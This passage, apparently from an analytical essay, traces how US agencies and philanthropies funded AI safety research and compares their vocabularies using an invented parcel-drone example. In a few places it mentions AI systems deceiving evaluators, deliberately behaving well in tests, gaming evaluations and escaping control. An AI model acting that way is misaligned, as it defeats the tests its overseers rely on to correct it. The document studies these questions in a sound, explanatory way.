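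Open Philanthropy reported in 2017 that Russell had influenced the NSF letter's language. By its account, Hector Munoz-Avila, an NSF programme director, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter that followed the Puerto Rico conference. Russell then argued for wording similar to the Future of Life Institute's call for proposals. Open Philanthropy did not know whether Munoz-Avila was also responding to the institute's $7 million grant competition. If he was not, the institute influenced the NSF through an open letter that cost almost nothing.

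The wording of the NSF's letter fits this account. The NSF wanted systems to "behave as intended", which is close to the open letter's aim that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". Self-modification had also been one of the institute's long-term topics. But the NSF left out value learning, human-level AI and the danger of losing control, so a researcher could have answered its letter without any interest in those subjects.

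The letter also brought no new money. The NSF described it as "neither a special competition nor a new program". Proposals went to an existing programme, Robust Intelligence, where they competed with all other submissions for the same budget. The NSF could return a proposal unread if it did not clearly fit that programme. The letter may still have helped applicants by confirming that self-monitoring was within the programme's scope. But without a separate competition there was no separate list of winners, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the letter changed what the NSF funded.

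In its 2018 solicitation *Smart and Autonomous Systems (S&AS)*, the NSF expected to spend $12 million on 15 to 25 projects about machines that could work in the physical world with little or no supervision. Much as in 2015, it wanted "cognizant" machines that understood their limits, anticipated failures and recovered from them. The machines should also be interruptible, a modest version of corrigibility, and follow ethical and legal rules. One of its examples was a drone that turns off its camera when pointed into someone's home.

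The solicitation did not mention the 2015 letter, so the link between them is plausible but unproven. The NSF also excluded research relevant only to software without a physical body. A proposal about a language model that could detect its own limits would therefore have been ineligible.

### Explainable AI and the 2015 competition

Open Philanthropy also suggested that DARPA's Explainable AI programme might be related to the interest and press coverage that the 2015 competition had attracted, but it had no specific evidence of a connection. It had helped fund the competition, so it had a reason to look for wider effects.

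The dates allow for the Future of Life Institute to have had some influence on DARPA's Explainable AI programme. The institute opened its competition in January 2015, and DARPA formulated the programme sometime that year before publishing its solicitation in August 2016. But deep learning had been spreading since 2012, and DARPA attributed the need for the programme to machine learning methods that users could not understand, which would have been a sufficient reason even without the institute.

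The subjects match less well than the dates. Neural networks that people could not interpret were central to DARPA's programme, whereas the institute had funded very little work on deep learning. Veloso's grant for robots that explain their actions was much closer to DARPA's interests, but it was one award out of 37. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics such as Russell might have more influence over NSF and DARPA solicitations than it had expected. The NSF letter supports this conclusion, but the Explainable AI programme provides very little further support.

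### The White House workshop of June 2016

In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, announced four workshops on AI and a working group of federal agencies. Carnegie Mellon University co-hosted the workshop on safety and control in Pittsburgh on 28 June. Spice (2016) wrote in the university's announcement, *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, that 17 technical experts would take part.

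According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the organisers wanted AI researchers, the people who applied AI, and assurance specialists to work together. Their example was an autonomous vehicle driving through a highway construction zone on a rainy night. Its safety would be harder to establish if the vehicle was still learning, and harder again if it had to deal with other learning systems.

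The university also held a technical workshop the day before. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists the speakers for both days. Speakers at the workshop included Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute and Dario Amodei, who then worked at Google and advised Open Philanthropy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with Amodei as lead author, had come out that month. Amodei spoke in the same session as Robert Rahmer of IARPA, and Ed Felten of OSTP took part on both days.

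The public workshop had speakers from DARPA, IARPA, the NSF and the National Security Council, but none from the Future of Life Institute or Open Philanthropy. Two of the institute's grantees, Veloso and Dietterich, did speak. The organisers planned to present the first day's results at the public event, so officials who missed Mallah's and Amodei's talks may still have heard a summary.

The programme is good evidence that the two sides met, but weaker evidence that they discussed a common research agenda, because the organisers were trying to connect a different pair of groups: people who built AI and people who certified complex systems. Both groups could work on the example of the vehicle in the construction zone without considering machines more intelligent than people.

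DARPA's John Launchbury spoke at the public workshop six weeks before the agency published its Explainable AI solicitation. DARPA had formulated the programme the year before, so it did not originate at the workshop.

### Long-term safety in the national plan

In October 2016 the White House published two documents on AI. One was *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the government. The council concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", reasoning that the best near-term policies would be almost the same whether or not those worries were justified. It also recommended research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result very promising.

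The council's reasoning works for policies that reduce both kinds of risk, such as hiring officials who understand AI. It works less well for research budgets, because a grant for certifying medical devices does little to advance value learning. The right balance between the two kinds of research depends heavily on how likely and how serious the long-term danger is.

The second document, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), set priorities for federal research and had a chapter on safety and security. The chapter covered explainability, verification, defences against attack and "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". It cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the research priorities paper by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark. It also listed "goal misspecification", the problem illustrated by Russell's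 vacuum cleaner, among the main challenges for safe AI.

The passage on long-term safety was two sentences long. In the first, the plan's authors wrote that AI systems might eventually make substantial changes to their own software, which they called "recursive self-improvement". In the second, they asked for four kinds of research:

- *Self-monitoring architectures* would check whether a system still behaved consistently with its designers' original goals.
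- *Confinement strategies* would prevent the release of a system while people were evaluating it.
- *Value learning* would allow a system to infer its users' values, goals or intentions.
- *Resistant value frameworks* would come with a proof that self-modification could not change the system's values.

The last of these could make a mistake permanent. Suppose a machine rewrites its code to run faster, and a proof guarantees that its goal will stay the same. This protects users if the goal was right, but if it was wrong, the machine will pursue the same wrong goal more efficiently. In its research on corrigibility, MIRI studied how programmers could still correct such a machine, but this passage of the plan did not mention correction.

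The NSF letter seems to have influenced the plan as well. The plan says that systems operating alone for long periods might need "self-assessment, self-diagnosis, and self-repair", which were among the letter's main ideas. Lynne Parker, who co-chaired the task force behind the plan, ran the NSF division that had issued the letter, and Munoz-Avila contributed to the plan. Parker's co-chair, Jason Matheny of IARPA, later led the think tank that Open Philanthropy funded at Georgetown.

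But government research on self-monitoring was much older than the letter. The plan's example was software that NASA developed in 2003 to detect unusual behaviour in a machine's data. NASA used it on the space shuttle and the International Space Station. Russell may have encouraged the NSF to emphasise the subject, but he did not introduce the government to it.

The plan provided no money for long-term safety. It said only that funding programmes "may need to be established" to carry out the national research agenda. It put the government's 2015 spending on unclassified research in AI-related technologies at about $1.1 billion. One per cent of that would have been about $11 million, well above the total cost of the Future of Life Institute's competition.

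The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), the Trump administration's update of the 2016 plan, repeated the passage on long-term safety word for word. This is limited evidence of support for long-term safety, because the update kept much of the 2016 text and put new introductions in front of it. Nobody who answered the public consultation had asked for any of the original strategies to be removed.

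The new introduction to the safety chapter was mainly about trustworthy systems and attacks on machine learning. It also called for ways to contain AI and for safety methods that would keep up with its growing abilities. An accompanying list of recent work included new guidance for automated vehicles, two IARPA programmes on AI security, DARPA's GARD programme, and the Pentagon's commitment to lead in military ethics and AI safety, none of which was about value alignment.

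The list was a selection, so it does not prove that agencies funded no such research. The off-switch paper came from researchers supported in part by the NSF. But if the 2016 passage had led to a programme of its own, this list would have been the obvious place to mention it.

The Biden administration removed the passage in 2023. In its place, the White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* named "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence as a long-term danger. It also named specification gaming, in which a system learns to meet a numerical target without doing the intended task. The plan described such risks as hard to quantify and in need of more research. Although the government had become more direct about the danger, the plan dropped the four research topics of 2016. By then, the NSF had opened a joint programme with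 Open Philanthropy.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The NSF published its call for the joint programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, on 27 February 2023. The agency and its partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, offered $20 million over two years. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. The NSF planned at most five small and four large awards in each round. If all nine received the maximum, they would cost $10 million, the budget for one year.

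Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the NSF for the programme. If that was the whole philanthropic contribution, it paid for a quarter of the planned budget. Open Philanthropy says it also gave $309,441 to the National Academies for research on machine learning in safety-critical environments. The academies advise the federal government but are not part of it.

Under the partnership, Open Philanthropy gave its money to the NSF to distribute, whereas Amazon had paid researchers directly in the NSF's fairness programme. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could see proposals and watch the review, which Amazon could not. They could also read the reviewers' comments with the names removed and receive the researchers' reports, but the NSF made every decision. Open Philanthropy had therefore accepted a smaller role than in 2015, when its adviser Amodei sat on the panel that chose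 the Future of Life Institute's winners.

The NSF asked for research on systems with machine learning components, in fields such as medicine, criminal justice, finance and self-driving cars. It also accepted work on general-purpose models that others might adapt. Every proposal had to state in plain English what safety meant for the whole system, and list the assumptions about the environment under which the system would be safe. Applicants also had to provide a way to measure how far the system met its safety requirements, and a plan to test that method. Larger projects had to include an experiment on a real system.

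These requirements came from the assurance tradition and follow the standard form of a verification result, which depends on stated assumptions about the environment. "Learning-enabled" was also DARPA's term, and any team in its Assured Autonomy programme would have been familiar with a demand for explicit assumptions and evidence.

The failures the NSF described owed more to the philanthropic side. The NSF wanted to prevent systems from "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is very close to the "competent misgeneralization" in Open Philanthropy's 2021 competition. It suggested that researchers might need to reverse-engineer a model's internal logic to find behaviour that testing would miss. Olah had given the same reason for his interpretability research, in almost the same words. The NSF also wanted systems to be resilient to "unknown unknowns", which had been Dietterich's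 subject in 2015, although engineers had long used the phrase.

In the solicitation, the NSF did not use the word "alignment" or mention superintelligence, deception or power-seeking. Applicants did not have to believe that AI might one day escape human control, whereas Open Philanthropy had asked applicants in 2021 to explain how their work would help prevent that. The solicitation does not show who proposed which phrases, and an NSF official could have taken them from published research without help from Open Philanthropy.

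Both traditions agreed that a good average score was not enough. If few test images show fog, a car's pedestrian detector can miss half the people in those images and still score well overall. The NSF thought it might be impossible to verify a learned component for every possible input, so it suggested testing on systematically generated data from realistic but "appropriately pessimistic" conditions.

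The NSF ruled out projects that would make a system safer mainly by making it more accurate. This made it harder for researchers to present work they were already doing as safety research, a problem Open Philanthropy had noticed after 2015. For example, a more accurate pedestrian detector would not qualify by itself, but a method for recognising when fog had made the detector unreliable might.

Research on securing systems against adversaries was also ineligible, which excluded work like GARD. It was less clear whether this excluded research on a model that misled its own evaluators, because the model would not be an outside attacker and might well be achieving an unintended objective. A researcher could probably have proposed to study such a model, provided she could state precisely what safe behaviour would be.

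### What the joint programme funded

In October 2023 the NSF announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million in total. The average of about $991,000 per project was well above that in Open Philanthropy's own 2022 competition. Most of the projects continued research from control engineering and assurance. Princeton researchers planned a monitor that would watch robots and self-driving cars and intervene when necessary. A team from Virginia Tech and Berkeley worked on power systems in rare or unexpected conditions, and researchers at the University of Virginia planned to search for realistic driving scenarios in which existing software would fail.

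One of two projects at the University of Pennsylvania combined reinforcement learning with conformal methods, which turn past errors into a statistical guarantee. Suppose a robot has estimated its distance from obstacles in n earlier trials. Its engineers sort the errors from smallest to largest and choose an acceptable failure rate, α. They then take the error q at this position in the list:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

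The brackets mean "round up to a whole number". If the next trial comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones, the method guarantees:

P(next error ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 trials and a failure rate of 10%, k is 90. If the ninetieth smallest error is 0.8 metres, a robot that allows an extra 0.8 metres around an obstacle will leave enough room at least 90% of the time. The engineers do not need to understand the network that makes the estimates. But the guarantee may fail if conditions change, for example if all the trials were in daylight and the robot works at night. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison received an award to study how systems could detect data unlike what they normally see.

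Two projects were about generative AI. Harvard researchers planned checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT, and theirs was the only project with "long term" in its title. Researchers at UCLA and the University of Illinois wanted to verify and enforce safety constraints on systems that generate sequences, such as a sentence produced word by word. The NSF wrote that this would help "align AI systems with human values and societal norms", although it had not used such language in the solicitation.

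None of the 11 summaries describes work on a model's internal logic, even though the NSF had invited it. Interpretability researchers may not have applied, or may have found it hard to state the end-to-end safety requirement that the rules demanded. Knowing which neurons respond to wheels, for instance, does not show that a car will stop in time. The summaries are only a sentence or two long, so some projects may have included interpretability without mentioning it.

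The awards show that the two sides could fund the same research when they worked together, which would have been much less likely if their subjects had been completely separate. But proposals had to follow the NSF's rules, which suited researchers who already wrote specifications and listed assumptions. MIRI's mathematics of idealised agents would have been hard to fit into a plan for validating a real system.

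The programme had a second deadline in January 2024, and the NSF probably made awards in that round too. CPS-VO, an online community for researchers who study computer-controlled physical systems, lists a project with the programme's "SLES" label that was not among the first 11. The project appears beside an award that began in October 2024. The NSF has since archived the solicitation.

### Joint funding after 2024

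The British government has used the philanthropic side's vocabulary more openly. Its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. By 2026 the total had reached £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The partners included British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, and AI companies. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million.

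The institute defined alignment research as work on making AI do what people intend without causing harm, while people remain able to oversee and control it. It received more than 800 applications and chose 60 projects, some led by professors at American universities. Stanford researchers, for example, received support to make the results of AI training more predictable. A government could evidently pay for alignment research under that name and with private partners, but the institute named no US federal agency among its partners.

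The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a DARPA programme on interpretability, control and robustness, in collaboration with the NSF and the Commerce Department. These topics covered much of what both sides had been funding. As in 2016, the recommendation itself provided no money.

The NSF connected a different partnership to the Action Plan, announcing $100 million with Capital One and Intel for five AI research institutes and a central hub. The subjects included mental health, drug discovery, new materials, education, and collaboration between people and AI. The NSF was still sharing costs with private partners, but these partners were companies, and most of the research was about using AI rather than making it safe.

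## One failure described in five vocabularies

The NSF and Open Philanthropy wrote a joint call for proposals in 2023, so their vocabularies could be combined. But funders can use different words for the same problem or the same word for different problems. One way to tell these cases apart is to describe a single failure in each programme's language, then ask whether a remedy that satisfied one funder would also have satisfied the others.

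### A drone that looks for paint

In an invented example, a company trains a drone to deliver parcels to landing pads outside blocks of flats. Every pad at the training site has a white square painted on it, and the drone learns to land on the square instead of the pad. Both goals always earn the same score in training, so no number of flights at that site could reveal the difference, but ten flights with the square painted somewhere else probably would.

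In service the drone succeeds wherever it finds a square. Where the paint has worn away, it flies to the nearest patch of white, such as a pedestrian crossing, and lands there neatly. The city repaints squares less often in poorer districts, with these results:

| Districts | Deliveries | Pads without a square | Failed deliveries | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer | 800 | 16 | 16 | 2% |
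| Poorer | 200 | 40 | 40 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 56 | 56 | 5.6% |

### How each programme would have described it

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute would have called this a failure of validity, like that of Russell's vacuum cleaner. It might have funded research on how machines could work out what goal their designers intended, giving priority to methods that could also work on far more capable machines. The institute set no common test of success, but it encouraged applicants to state what papers, algorithms or software they would produce each year.

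In 2021 Open Philanthropy called this skilful pursuit of the wrong objective "competent misgeneralization", a more exact name. In a suitable project, researchers might have searched the drone's neural network for the place where "white square" had replaced "pad", or measured whether larger networks make such mistakes more often. Applicants had to explain how their results would help with the failures of advanced AI, so a repair that worked only on this drone would have had little value.

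DARPA's Explainable AI programme would have started with the drone's operator. She knows that about one delivery in 18 fails, but cannot predict which. DARPA would have paid for a model that could explain its choices and an interface to present the explanations. A saliency map would not help her much, since it would highlight the square and the pad beneath it together. If she learned that the drone looks for white paint, she could send a van to the 56 unmarked pads. DARPA would have measured success by comparing her decisions with and without explanations. In the evaluation framework that Gunning and Aha describe, correcting a system's errors counts as "extra credit". The programme therefore made it optional to remove the wrong objective, which was Open Philanthropy's main concern.

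Under DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, the failure would have been a lack of evidence. The company can show that the drone lands on the pad if a square is visible, but nothing on board checks whether one is. DARPA wanted monitors that could detect when a vehicle's surroundings differed from its training data, and assurance cases that connected those monitors to a safety claim. A successful project would have produced a stronger assurance case with fewer test flights and little extra computing. The engineers would not have needed to know what objective the drone had learned, as long as they could show where it would and would not land.

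The NSF and Amazon would have noticed that failures were ten times as common in poorer districts. In its first call for proposals, the NSF (2019) wrote that people should be able to accept a technology across differences such as income and geography, and it listed logistics as a possible application. The NSF might have funded an algorithm that adjusted quickly to data from different groups, or a statistical test that detected the disparity while the drones were flying. Researchers would have chosen their own measure of fairness, and their findings would have depended on that choice. The drone fails at every unmarked pad and no marked one, in rich and poor districts alike, so a measure that compares only pads in the same condition would find no unfairness. A measure that compares districts would find a failure rate of 20% in poorer districts and 2% in richer ones.

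### What the calls required

The calls for proposals differ most in the kind of system they assume and the evidence they require. DARPA did not name a group that Assured Autonomy should protect, so the program's entry is based on DARPA's examples, which are mainly about avoiding collisions.

| Call | Who needs protection | System assumed | Evidence required | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | Society, and ultimately humanity | Present systems and ones that "greatly supersede current capabilities" | Expert judgement of merit and likely benefit | Up to 3 years |
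| DARPA, Explainable AI, 2016 | Analysts and operators who depend on AI | Classifiers and simulated autonomous vehicles | Experiments with users, compared with existing systems | 4 years, from 2017 |
| DARPA, Assured Autonomy, 2017 | People and vehicles in a possible collision | Vehicles with a few learned components | Proofs, simulations, monitoring and physical trials | 4 years, from 2018 |
| NSF and Amazon, 2019 | Groups that AI might serve badly | Systems in use or close to it | Tests in real systems, with measures chosen by researchers | Up to 3 years |
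| Open Philanthropy, 2021 | Humanity | Systems more capable than their designers, studied through existing networks | A convincing account of how the results would reduce the risk | Up to 2 years |

The funders asked for different evidence largely because they were concerned with different systems. DARPA could run tests by putting an operator in front of a screen or a vehicle on a runway. Nobody could test a machine more capable than its designers, so Open Philanthropy asked for an argument and said its staff would examine it critically. An argument can contain mistakes that an experiment would expose, but the experiment couldn't be run until the machine existed. Open Philanthropy also gave researchers the least time, although its concern was the most distant. It was funding early steps and might invite successful researchers to apply for more.

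By 2026 the two sides no longer differed so clearly in how capable they assumed AI systems would be. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out the research agenda for the programme the White House recommended the previous year. DARPA developed it with the NSF and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One of its 15 challenges is to evaluate AI systems for scientific discovery when they surpass human experts. Eight leading AI companies and AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies agreed on the challenges at a workshop in January 2026.

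DARPA's view of whom to protect had changed less. It was still concerned mainly with national security missions and the personnel who carry them out. It also wanted results quickly. In its request for information, it described university projects lasting up to a year and costing $750,000 to $3 million or more.

### Explainable and interpretable

Many researchers distinguish explainability from interpretability roughly as DARPA and Olah did, using the first for knowledge meant for a user and the second for knowledge of the model's internal workings. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 participants took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, while explainability seemed to have a broader meaning. But the study found no consensus in the literature.

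In the drone example, solving the problem of interpretability would solve most of the problem of explanation. Suppose a researcher finds a group of neurons that respond to white squares and start the drone's descent. A diagram of those neurons would be useless to the operator, but someone could easily turn it into a warning she could use.

The reverse does not hold, because an engineer could cover the square with a tarpaulin, watch the drone fly to the nearest crossing, and give the operator the same warning without looking inside the network. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this kind of study "behavioral" interpretability and reserves "mechanistic" for the analysis of internal mechanisms. The behavioural test is enough for this drone, but it might not be for a system that deliberately behaved well in tests, one of the failures that worried Open Philanthropy.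 For ordinary faults, explainability and interpretability are often two ways of presenting similar knowledge, but deception would make them different problems.

Researchers also disagree about what a successful account of a network's internals would be. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual criteria guarantee a unique explanation for a given behaviour. Two accounts of the drone might both fit every recorded landing, one in which it looks for white and then a square, and another in which it looks for the square first. A researcher who wants the true algorithm would have to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues also discuss a more pragmatic standard, under which an explanation only has to help people predict or change a system's behaviour. That is close to what DARPA wanted for its operators in 2016, although DARPA tested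 whether users themselves could make the predictions.

In AI Forge, "interpretability" covers both meanings. DARPA now defines it as making the "behavior, decisions, and impacts of AI systems" understandable to humans, and includes both internal mechanisms and systems whose internals nobody can inspect. It warns that automated explanations may be "fluent but unfaithful", like the invented red spot on the woodpecker. "Interpretable" has largely replaced "explainable", but DARPA is still looking for methods that suit particular users.

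Interpretability researchers have divided their own subject further. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes six research orientations, including pragmatic, ambitious and automated interpretability, with different trade-offs between completeness, cost and applicability. Teams that all call their work "interpretability" can therefore have quite different ideas of what to produce.

Loose use of the term can mislead policymakers. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued against AI regulation in 2023 by falsely claiming that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem. Researchers have made progress in tracing parts of a network, but knowing how a drone detects white paint explains only a small part of what it does.

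### Assured and aligned

Assurance is about how much reason people have to believe that a system has a property such as alignment. In 2017 DARPA defined it as "a positive declaration intended to give confidence". Read literally, that includes unfounded declarations, but the programme also required evidence for each claim.

Suppose the company adds a monitor that sends the drone home unless it sees a white square at the pad's known coordinates. The monitor prevents all 56 bad landings, and the company can make a strong case that the drone will not land on a crossing. The company has assured this one safety property but has not aligned the drone, which still looks for paint, and 56 customers still do not get their parcels.

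Now suppose the company instead retrains the drone on unmarked pads, and it learns the intended objective, which is to look for pads. The company does not yet know this. If the drone makes 300 successful landings in a row at unmarked pads, the company can be 95% confident that it fails at fewer than 1% of such pads. If the company tests 300 ordinary deliveries instead, only about 17 will be to unmarked pads. If all 17 succeed, the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate at unmarked pads is below about 16%.

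Explaining the network could provide some of the missing evidence. DARPA researchers working on a later programme, CLARA, said that machine learning has weak assurance because it is difficult to explain, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. The drone's monitor works without any explanation of the network, so this difficulty is not always the obstacle. But a monitor that sends the drone home is not evidence that the drone will find the next unmarked pad, and understanding the network might help provide that evidence.

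Even if a company had solved alignment, it would still need evidence that its system was aligned, and assurance methods can supply that evidence only once the company has decided which claims to prove. Open Philanthropy wanted both alignment and assurance. Its staff sought powerful systems "that we are highly certain have desirable objectives", and an assurance case is meant to provide that high certainty. Their main claim concerned a system's objectives, whereas DARPA's teams could begin with a claim about a vehicle's position, which is much easier to write down and check.

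AI Forge has brought the alignment problem into a DARPA programme under the name "control". DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which is close to the usual meaning of alignment. DARPA also refers to "internal misalignment", in which an agent's learned goals differ from its operator's intent, and asks for research on "goal misgeneralization".

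Even this last term has changed meaning. In DARPA's definition, an ability that worked in training "fails catastrophically" in a new situation, while in Open Philanthropy's, the system keeps its abilities but uses them for the wrong objective. A drone that loses its way in fog and crashes fits only DARPA's definition. Better flying skills might prevent that crash, but they would only help the original drone reach more pedestrian crossings. A funder that treated the two cases as the same could pay for the wrong remedy.

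The programme's second set of challenges separates assurance from control more clearly than the first, which included preparing evidence for an assurance case as one of five challenges under control. GovSignals, which hosts the programme's application site, lists AI Assurance as a fourth research area in the second set, beside control, interpretability and adversarial robustness.

The new area also includes checking scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise. Open Philanthropy had funded work on much the same problem as alignment research, describing it as human feedback on tasks that people find hard to judge. If the drone redesigned the city's delivery network and nobody could tell whether the plan was good, a reliable way to judge it would help both funders. Open Philanthropy would have worried about rewarding a bad plan in training, and DARPA would have worried about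 relying on one in a mission.

### Trustworthy and beneficial

A system is trustworthy if people have good reason to rely on it for a particular purpose, but whether it is beneficial depends on its effects, including whether that purpose was good. The Future of Life Institute made this distinction in 2015, writing that AI research had so far focused on techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose". It described its interest in benefits to society as a significant expansion of the field.

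A trustworthy drone, one that finds every pad, serves all districts equally and explains its mistakes, might still put couriers out of work or keep residents awake at night. The institute's call covered some of these effects through economics and law, but research on landing pads would not address them. Conversely, a drone that fails 5.6% of the time might save lives by carrying urgent medicine, though a hospital would be unwise to use it without a backup.

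The NSF combined parts of both ideas. It wanted trustworthy systems and wanted their benefits to be "broadly available across all segments of society". If the company responded to criticism by withdrawing from the poorer districts, the gap in failure rates would disappear, because the company would fly only where the rate is 2%. A fairness test that counted only completed flights would show an improvement, even though people in the poorer districts had lost the service.

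DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022) uses "trustworthy" more narrowly than the NSF, which also requires fairness and accountability. A drone with a well-tested monitor could meet DARPA's standard and still leave one in five parcels undelivered in poorer districts.

The agencies nevertheless agreed about why trust mattered. The NSF expected its research to broaden the acceptance of AI. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications* (2017), DARPA hoped that assurance would promote trust in autonomous machines and speed their adoption. Open Philanthropy was more worried about people adopting systems too soon. Its staff thought companies and armed forces might deploy powerful systems with undesirable objectives if safer ones were slower or more expensive to build. An agency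 official might therefore have asked what evidence would let the drone company expand, while a philanthropic programme officer might have asked what would persuade the company to wait.

This difference survives in 2026. On its *AI Forge* web page, DARPA lists faster adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies among the results it hopes for. Fairness has not survived in the same way. None of the 15 challenges published in June concerns unequal errors between groups of people, although the NSF helped develop the programme. "Beneficial" has no close equivalent there either. DARPA wants evidence that a system's performance is "aligned with our national security interests", a narrower aim than benefit to society and a different sense of "aligned" from Open Philanthropy's. AI Forge is a national security programme, so it is weak evidence of what civilian agencies would fund.

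### Control, robust and validation

An aircraft engineer could report that the drone was under control during every failed delivery, because it followed its chosen path to the crossing and landed smoothly. In the Future of Life Institute's call, control meant that people could still direct a system after it began to operate. An operator who can order the drone home has that kind of control, even if the drone has the wrong objective. She lacks control in the AI Forge sense, because the drone does not reliably do what she intends.

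In 2015, the Future of Life Institute used "robust" broadly, to mean that a system's benefits were guaranteed, so a drone that could not cope with worn paint was not robust. In AI Forge, DARPA limits "adversarial robustness" to deliberate attacks. The drone's weakness belongs in that category if a thief paints a white square in his garden to collect other people's parcels, but not if rain washes a square away.

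The same learned objective causes both failures, yet a remedy for one may not help with the other. The company could print a secret code on each square and train the drone to ignore any square without it. This would defeat the thief, but the drone could no longer land wherever the code had worn off, so deliveries might fail more often than before.

"Validation" had at least three meanings. For the Future of Life Institute, it meant checking whether a system that met its requirements would still do something unwanted. DARPA's Explainable AI solicitation used "model validation" to mean checking whether a psychological theory could predict how well explanations worked. The NSF listed "validation of fairness" as a topic without defining it, though it presumably meant checking that a system was fair. Machine learning researchers also use the word for testing a model on examples held back from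 training. The drone would easily pass that kind of validation if all the held-back examples came from the same site, where every pad had a white square.

Testing may also fail if the system can recognise a test. In its 2021 call, Open Philanthropy quoted Bostrom's argument that observing a superintelligent machine in a confined environment could not validate its safety. DARPA's assurance programme had prepared for hostile surroundings, but its 2017 presentation did not mention the possibility that a vehicle might mislead its testers. By 2026 DARPA was warning that capable agents could "game" an evaluation once they learned they were in one, and was asking for tests that look for deception.

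## How separate the researchers were

By 2022 philanthropies and federal agencies were asking for different evidence about different kinds of systems. They may still have funded many of the same researchers, because a researcher can describe the same work differently to each funder. If the two sides had built separate fields, researchers would rarely have taken money from both, and those funded by one side would rarely have cited or written papers with those funded by the other. The available studies of publications test this only indirectly. Some compare AI safety with AI ethics and others sort papers by subject, but none compares philanthropically funded research with government-funded research.

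### Safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 114 safety or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant. They labeled papers with keywords from only one list as purely safety or purely ethics, and the other 9.5% as mixed. They labeled authors the same way. Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers, linking any two who had co-written one.

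In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side. If people had chosen partners at random, the figure would have been about 51%, so the preference was strong. But the 83.1% seems to leave out an important group. Let s be the number of collaborations between two safety researchers, e the number between two ethics researchers, and c the number between one of each. Roytburg and Miller give these shares:

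s ÷ (s + c) = 73.5%

e ÷ (e + c) = 68.2%

These two equations imply that s is about 2.77c and e about 2.14c, so the share of all collaborations on the same side is:

(s + e) ÷ (s + e + c) = 4.92 ÷ 5.92 = 83.1%

This matches the published figure exactly, which suggests that Roytburg and Miller counted only these three kinds of collaboration. But 51% of the people in the network were mixed, having used keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller must have either left these people out or assigned each of them to the nearer side. Either way, the figure doesn't support their conclusion that more than four in five collaborations were between people who worked exclusively on one subject.

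They also measured how many steps of co-authorship separated two people. Someone's co-author is one step away, and a co-author's co-author is two. The table gives the share of pairs connected within five and seven steps:

| Pair | Within 5 steps | Within 7 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 16.9% | 33.8% |

With the real labels, 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each side were connected within five steps. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure rose to 21.5%, so the two sides were farther apart than chance would explain. But pairs of ethics researchers were even less likely to be connected than mixed pairs, so part of the distance comes from how scattered ethics research was.

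The links between safety and ethics researchers also depended on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups. Roytburg and Miller call this fragile, but the figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of the dependence would exist in any network with a few very prolific authors.

The larger problem for a comparison of funders is that the keywords would split both government and philanthropic research between safety and ethics. The safety list includes "explainability", "robustness" and "formal verification", so most research from DARPA's Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy programmes would count as safety, along with Open Philanthropy's alignment grants. The NSF's programme with Amazon would count mostly as ethics. So would some of the Future of Life Institute's grants, because "machine ethics"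 is on the ethics list.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) defines safety more narrowly, as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, only 27.3% met this definition. Another 31.0% were classified separately as work on reliability and explanation, which is much closer to what DARPA was funding. A study of collaboration between researchers in these two categories would be more informative about the funders than a comparison of safety with ethics, but Silva and Oduro counted papers and did not examine co-authorship.

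Little of Silva and Oduro's evidence comes from before 2023. Among 69,290 papers at ten conferences, 2,182 met the narrow definition, but only about 160 of those appeared from 2020 to 2022. Research on highly capable systems was so rare at the main conferences in those years that a few active groups could have determined whether the two sides looked close or distant.

### Maps of the subject

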